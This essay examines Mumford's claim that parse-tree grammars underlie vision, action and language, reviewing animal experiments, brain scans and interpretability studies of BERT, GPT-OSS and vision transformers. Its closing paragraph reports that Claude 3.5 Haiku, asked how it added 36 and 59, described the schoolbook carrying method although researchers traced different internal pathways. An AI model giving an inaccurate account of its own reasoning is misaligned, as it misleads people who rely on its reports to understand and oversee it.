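Mumford's definition of grammar doesn't require recursion, so his argument doesn't depend on whether Pirahã has it. He calls the language "vastly simplified", but its verbs take suffixes from sixteen classes. Much of its structure is inside words, as in his example of Sanskrit, which fuses simple words into compound ones.

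### Hierarchy without syntax

A critic can accept Mumford's trees and still deny that they amount to syntax. Bolhuis and colleagues quote the view that movements are more like the "sequence of letters in the alphabet" than like the words of a sentence. This comparison is unfair because the alphabet has one fixed order and no substitutes, whereas a cook can swap ingredients and do some steps in either order. Pulvermüller also appeals to nesting in action in his answer to Moro.

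This does not answer Moro's objection about functional categories or solve the problem of silent copies. One action can serve two purposes, as when someone opens the refrigerator for both the jam and the milk, but it still happens at one point in the plan. Nothing in Mumford's examples of action works like the "what" in "what boys eat".

Recursion itself may be easier to find outside language. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005), replying to Chomsky's side, used a display of x's that people see as pairs, pairs of pairs, and larger clusters, in a pattern that could continue indefinitely. This is a better visual example than Mumford's faces because each cluster contains smaller clusters. It shows that people can see the pattern, though they might need only three or four fixed levels of grouping to do so.

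The linguist Leonard Talmy takes a view between Mumford's and Chomsky's. He thinks that language, vision and other cognitive systems each share some structural properties with the others and have some of their own. Hierarchy could then be shared, while silent copies occur only in language. This view fits the examples better than a single grammar for everything or a language faculty that shares nothing important with other systems.

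### Form, machinery and ancestry

Mumford's statement that grammar in language extends older grammars runs three claims together:

- **Shared form:** the same kind of diagram describes sentences, scenes and actions.
- **Shared machinery:** the same brain circuits process them.
- **Shared ancestry:** the circuits for language evolved from circuits that animals already used for seeing and acting.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the small bones of the mammalian middle ear evolved from jaw bones but are now used for hearing. Language could similarly have evolved from the control of action and have its own circuits today.

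The best evidence for shared machinery comes from tool use. In 2021 Simon Thibault, Claudio Brozzoli and colleagues scanned the brains of people planning to move pegs with long pliers and reading sentences such as "The writer that the poet admires writes the paper". Both tasks produced similar patterns of activity in the basal ganglia, the deep brain structures that Lieberman had singled out. Practice with the pliers also improved people's understanding of such sentences, and practice with the sentences improved their use of the pliers.

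Practice at moving the pegs by hand did not help with the sentences. This is awkward for Mumford, because reaching, grasping and inserting have parts inside parts with or without pliers. The tool may add a level to the hierarchy, but then the result applies only to complicated actions, or to tools in particular, rather than to action in general.

Other evidence favours separate systems. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located the language areas of the cortex in each participant individually, since averaging across people can blur neighbouring areas. Most of these areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music and tests of working memory. Arithmetic has brackets within brackets, so a general processor for trees should have responded to it. The two studies are compatible, because the basal ganglia could help with both sentences and tools while the cortical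 areas specialise in language. But Mumford's strongest claim, that one system handles all these trees, looks doubtful.

Experiments on animals have mostly tested patterns of sound or symbols. Hauser and Fitch found that tamarin monkeys noticed violations of a very simple grammar without any training, but not of a grammar one level higher in Chomsky's hierarchy. Other researchers trained starlings and baboons for months, over tens of thousands of trials, until they mastered a pattern of embedding. Hauser and colleagues object that children learn without such training and that the animals generalised very little. They would be more impressed if animals picked up a procedure spontaneously and applied it far beyond the examples. This is fair, because an animal can often pass such tests without using a tree structure. For example, it can recognise a pattern of two A's followed by two B's, or three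 followed by three, just by counting.

The natural calls of animals offer even less. *Compositionality in animals and humans* (Townsend, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) finds no evidence of Merge in other species, but it compares animals' combinations of calls to the simplest human phrases, which have no hierarchy. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine two calls so that one modifies the meaning of the other. Mumford claims that animals have grammar in what they see and do, not in how they communicate, so none of this counts for or against him.

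Work from Stanislas Dehaene's group is more relevant because it tests vision. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues asked people and baboons to pick the odd shape out of six quadrilaterals. People did better when the other five were regular, like squares, and this held for French adults, kindergartners and Himba people in Namibia with little schooling. Baboons learned the task, but regularity didn't help them. The researchers suggested that only humans describe shapes in a kind of mental language, built from elements such as parallel sides and right angles. If so, a fairly close relative lacks at least one kind of structure in human vision, and Mumford can't assume that all mammals see as we do. Baboons might still divide a scene into objects and parts, which the task didn't test.

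In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder gave a similar task to two carrion crows, and regularity did help them. This seems to support Mumford's inclusion of many birds among the animals with grammar. But the last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago, and baboons are far more closely related to us. If baboons really lack the ability, crows and humans probably evolved it separately, so they would share a form but not the common origin that Mumford wants.

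Biologists have shown in other cases that a new signal made use of an old ability. Hauser and colleagues describe the túngara frog, whose males add "chucks" to their calls. Females prefer these calls and have an inner-ear organ tuned to the chucks. Related species whose males never chuck have ears with much the same tuning, so the tuning did not evolve to help females choose better mates by their chucks. It came first, and the males evolved a sound to exploit it.

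Mumford similarly argues that brains could already handle trees, and that language built on this ability. To test this in the same way, researchers would have to identify a circuit that people need for sentences, then show that its counterpart in animals that don't talk does similar work on scenes or actions. The basal ganglia are an obvious place to look, since all vertebrates have them.

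## Whether neural networks contain parse trees

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network, and they can alter a few units and rerun the same input. Nobody can do either with a working brain, so networks are a good place to ask whether a system that handles sentences must contain parse trees.

Mumford had believed since the 1980s that thinking requires grammars, while others believed that a simple network could learn complicated tasks without being given one. He writes in his book that he dismissed the second view as "wishful thinking" for almost three decades, until the successes of the 2010s became undeniable. He explained what had changed his mind in *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (Mumford, 2020), and expanded that explanation into the chapter that follows the one on parse trees.

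Neural networks contain lists of numbers where Mumford had expected parse trees. Early recordings from the visual cortex suggested that each cell responds to one particular thing, and neuroscientists joked about a cell that fires only at the sight of your grandmother. But in higher visual areas, what an animal saw was represented only by the joint activity of many cells, an arrangement called a distributed representation. Language models have something similar. They represent each word by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The vectors still have a useful geometry. If you subtract the vector for "male" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "female", the nearest word is "queen".

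Most current language models are transformers, whose design does not include a parse tree. A transformer has many layers, and each layer adjusts every word's vector using the vectors of other words. Components called attention heads set how much weight each of those other words gets.

### The structural probe

The result that most impressed Mumford came from Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). They studied BERT, a Google transformer trained to guess missing words and judge whether one sentence follows another. They wanted to know whether its vectors contained dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases.

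In one common style of dependency tree for "The keys to the cabinet are old", "old" is at the top, "are" and "keys" are both attached to "old", and "cabinet" is attached to "keys". The verb "are" agrees with "keys", which is two links away in the tree, and not with "cabinet", which is next to it in the sentence but three links away in the tree. In the older style that Hewitt and Manning used, "to" comes between "keys" and "cabinet", so "cabinet" is four links from "are".

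The probe looks for these distances among the vectors:

squared distance = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words, and B is a matrix that picks out part of the information in them. Hewitt and Manning took sentences that people had already parsed and adjusted B until the squared distances matched the numbers of links as closely as possible. Then they applied the same B to new sentences, joining the words so that the total distance was as small as possible.

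Suppose B sends "are" to (0, 0, 0), "old" to (1, 0, 0), "keys" to (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" to (1, 1, 1). The squared distances from "are" are then 1, 2 and 3, as in the tree. Each link is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't match every tree. If three words are each linked to a fourth, each must be one unit from the fourth and two units from the other two. Every pair of the three would then have to lie on opposite sides of the fourth, but only one pair can.

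Mumford reports that the probe recovered the true parse tree "with 80% accuracy" in about 20 dimensions. The best score was 82.5%, but this is the share of individual links the probe placed correctly, ignoring their direction, not the share of sentences it parsed correctly. If errors were independent, it would get a 21-word sentence entirely right about 2% of the time, though errors probably cluster, so the real figure may be higher. For comparison, linking each word to the next gets 48.9%, and a probe of a network layer with random weights gets 59.8%. Mumford's figure of 20 dimensions also looks too low, since Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy kept improving up to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024. But he was right about the main point, that BERT's vectors contain a lot of syntax that nobody taught it.

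An undirected tree still lacks the parts inside parts that Mumford's grammars need. Cutting the link between "keys" and "cabinet" divides the sentence in two, but you can't tell which piece belongs inside the other without knowing which end is the top. Hewitt and Manning built a second probe for depth, and it found the top word in about 90% of sentences. Neither probe identifies the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) attempts to identify it.

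### Reading a tree out of a network

Mumford concluded that the network learns syntax but "doesn't make explicit use of the syntax to solve problems". In 2020 he wrote that BERT was using the hidden syntax to guess missing words. In the book he wrote that it was "presumably" using it, and the qualification was needed because a probe shows only that a researcher can read a tree out of the vectors. It doesn't show whether the network uses the tree, so it can't establish his conclusion that the network makes no explicit use of it either.

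Critics also doubted that probes were detecting syntax in the network. A powerful enough probe might learn to parse by itself, relying little on the network. In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which they gave each word a random label and tested whether a probe could learn the labels. If it can, its success on real grammar is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar.

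Another possibility is that probes rely on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in their test sentences with invented ones that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The grammar stayed the same, but scores on a probe closely related to the structural probe fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. BERT still beat a baseline that doesn't use context by 20.4 points. On the structural probe, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were trained on ordinary sentences and may be at fault.

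Probes also favour words that are close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested them on BERT and two larger models, Mistral and Llama 2. When the verb was three words from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes did badly on deeply nested structures, and they failed on simple sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where the adjacent noun, "cat", misled them, as "cabinet" can in the sentence about the keys. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives a more encouraging example, in which BERT represents a subject and verb as close despite several nouns between them, but this is an illustration, not a systematic test.

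Language models themselves are good at choosing the right verb in such sentences, so either they have a tree that the probe misreads, or they get the verb right in some other way. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports probing 32 models for parse trees and testing whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The accuracy of the trees recovered from a model did not clearly predict its test results. If models relied on the tree that probes find, I would expect at least some relationship.

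### Changing the tree

A better way to find out whether a network uses a tree is to alter the tree and see whether the output changes. In 2021 Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy used probes to alter the vectors of BERT-based models to fit a different parse. The predictions of some of the models shifted accordingly. Mumford's claim, which he qualified with "presumably", needed this kind of evidence, although the evidence covers only some models and a few constructions.

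Newer experiments often use distributed alignment search, which did best in a 2024 comparison that *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes. To study agreement, a researcher could run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet". The method searches the space of vectors for a direction that carries the difference. The researcher then copies the value along that direction from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "are" instead of "is", the copied value affects its choice of verb. But Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such interventions can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

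In 2025 Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald applied this approach to sentences like Mumford's example about the professor, where a phrase at the start fills a gap much later. They found that models treat several such constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in similar ways. Linguists had long grouped these constructions together. But *Filling in the Mechanisms* reports stronger effects when both sentences had animate subjects or both had inanimate ones, so the models' treatment of syntax isn't entirely separate from meaning.

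It is also hard to locate syntax within a network. Some attention heads link verbs to their subjects so regularly that they seem responsible for agreement. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this by disrupting those heads and comparing the effect with the same disruption elsewhere. Syntactic information was still available through other pathways, so a head that tracks a grammatical relation need not be where the model computes it.

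The most impressive interventions are in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They test whether a network's vectors combine "roles", which are positions in a structure, with "fillers", which occupy those positions. In "7 − 3", the fillers are 7 and 3. If an edit to the network's internal states swaps them, the model should answer −4 instead of 4. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, coding and language, the average success rate was 90.3%. Information about the identity of each token (a word or piece of a word) was fairly local, but information about structure was spread across many tokens.

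This is close to two of Mumford's conditions for a grammar, that different parts can fill the same slot and that the same part can appear in different places. It also makes his contrast between explicit and implicit trees look too simple. The structure is distributed, because no single unit stands for a slot. Yet the network computes with that structure, because changing it changes the answer in the expected way. A swap in a short expression doesn't show that the network represents many levels of nesting, though, and the evidence from probes is weakest for deep nesting.

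These results give mixed support to Mumford's argument about animals. They make it more plausible that a system which handles structured input well will come to represent the structure, even if nobody builds it in. But BERT learned from text alone, without seeing or moving anything, so a system can learn the grammar of sentences without first having a grammar for vision or action. Human brains may still have acquired these grammars in the order Mumford suggests, but his argument can't depend on that order being necessary.

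### Objects and parts in vision models

In the book, Mumford wrote that transformers were "only beginning to make any significant headway" in computer vision. This is out of date. In *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA*, a paper based on his July 2023 talk, he discusses Google's Vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image much as a language model treats words. He doesn't return to grammar there.

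Vision transformers seem to pick out objects and their parts. In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues found that one trained on unlabelled images had attention heads that outlined the main object in an image. Shir Amir and colleagues found that a model trained this way had similar vectors for corresponding parts of different kinds of animal. Like the structural probe's results, these findings concern what researchers can read out of a model.

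In an older kind of network that generates pictures, David Bau and colleagues switched off units associated with trees, and the trees disappeared from the scenes. When they switched on units associated with doors, doors appeared on buildings but not in the sky. This looks like one of Mumford's constraints on how parts combine, and the network applied it while making the picture. However, the constraint involves only one or two levels of hierarchy.

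Recognising objects requires less than this. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that looked at small patches of a photograph and added up the evidence from each, ignoring how the patches were arranged. Its top five guesses included the right label for about 87% of the photographs in a standard test. A network that names the object in a photograph may therefore have no parse of the photograph.

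Geoffrey Hinton wanted networks to have part-whole trees, but a network's wiring is fixed and every image needs a different tree. In 2021 he proposed a design, GLOM, in which each patch of an image has a vector for every level of the tree. Patches on a nose would all have the same vector at the level of the nose, and would share another vector with the rest of the face one level up. Each island of matching vectors would be a node. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea, not a working system, but it shows that a tree can be both distributed and fairly easy to see.

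### Do these networks make explicit grammars unnecessary?

Mumford now thinks that trees need not be "an explicit part of cognitive algorithms". He expects implicit trees to help when engineers join two networks, such as one for vision and one for movement. New layers would find the nodes that both trees share and combine them into a larger implicit tree. Researchers could test this speculation by training the two networks separately, joining them, and checking whether a part that both had learned takes on a common representation.

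Mumford's example of explicit trees is Song-Chun Zhu's And-Or graphs, which Zhu kept building. In 2019 he and his colleagues described a robot that opened medicine bottles using a grammar of steps learned from human demonstrations, together with a model of the forces it sensed. It succeeded with bottles it hadn't encountered before. People trusted the robot more when they watched a display of its internal decisions than when they read a summary. In 2020 Zhu and others criticised mainstream AI for using huge amounts of data on narrow tasks, and called for systems that do many tasks with little data.

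Zhu's claim about what intelligence requires looks much weaker than it did in 2006, because language models now handle almost any sentence without a built-in grammar. His better argument is that people can inspect an explicit tree. But in the robot study, the explanations people trusted most didn't necessarily come from the components that contributed most to the robot's success.

The same models led to new debate about Chomsky's universal grammar. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi, who had worked with Everett on the Pirahã stories, argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar without an inborn capacity for it. Mumford had already moved toward a similar view. He writes in the book that people know their language's grammar "not by rules but by endless experiences of its usage", which he considers about as far from universal grammar as possible.

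Chomsky's defenders reply that a model is trained on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps tens of millions. Universal grammar is supposed to explain how children learn language from so little, so a model's success with far more data doesn't show that children could learn without it. Roni Katzir added that a theory of language has to distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones, whereas a language model gives only probabilities.

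In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, including one that puts the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, so Chomsky's claim was wrong for GPT-2, although some of the differences were small.

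I think Piantadosi is right that nobody can still claim that learning grammar from examples requires an inborn grammar. That removes one argument for universal grammar, but leaves open how children learn grammar from far less data. The interventions also give Chomsky's side some support. If models learn to process questions and relative clauses alike, the abstract patterns that linguists described are real features of language, whether or not anyone is born knowing them.

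### Machines that are hard to understand

Mumford's change of mind led him to warn that if thinking must use distributed representations, future AI systems will be "hard to impossible to understand", and people won't know why a machine reached its conclusion. He found this "very disconcerting". An explicit parse tree would at least show which parts the machine had grouped together.

Mumford softened this view in a note he added while the book was in proof. He had learned from lectures by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene that some cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys respond to particular qualities of a face, such as age, hair length or whether it is smiling. He took this to suggest that single cells may reveal part of a thought.

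Research on language models also supports the softer version. The edits to GPT-OSS show that researchers can find structure spread over many tokens and change it with predictable results. But they knew what structure to look for, such as the order of two numbers, and about one edit in ten still failed. Finding out why a model gave an answer is harder when nobody knows what kind of reason to look for.

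In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
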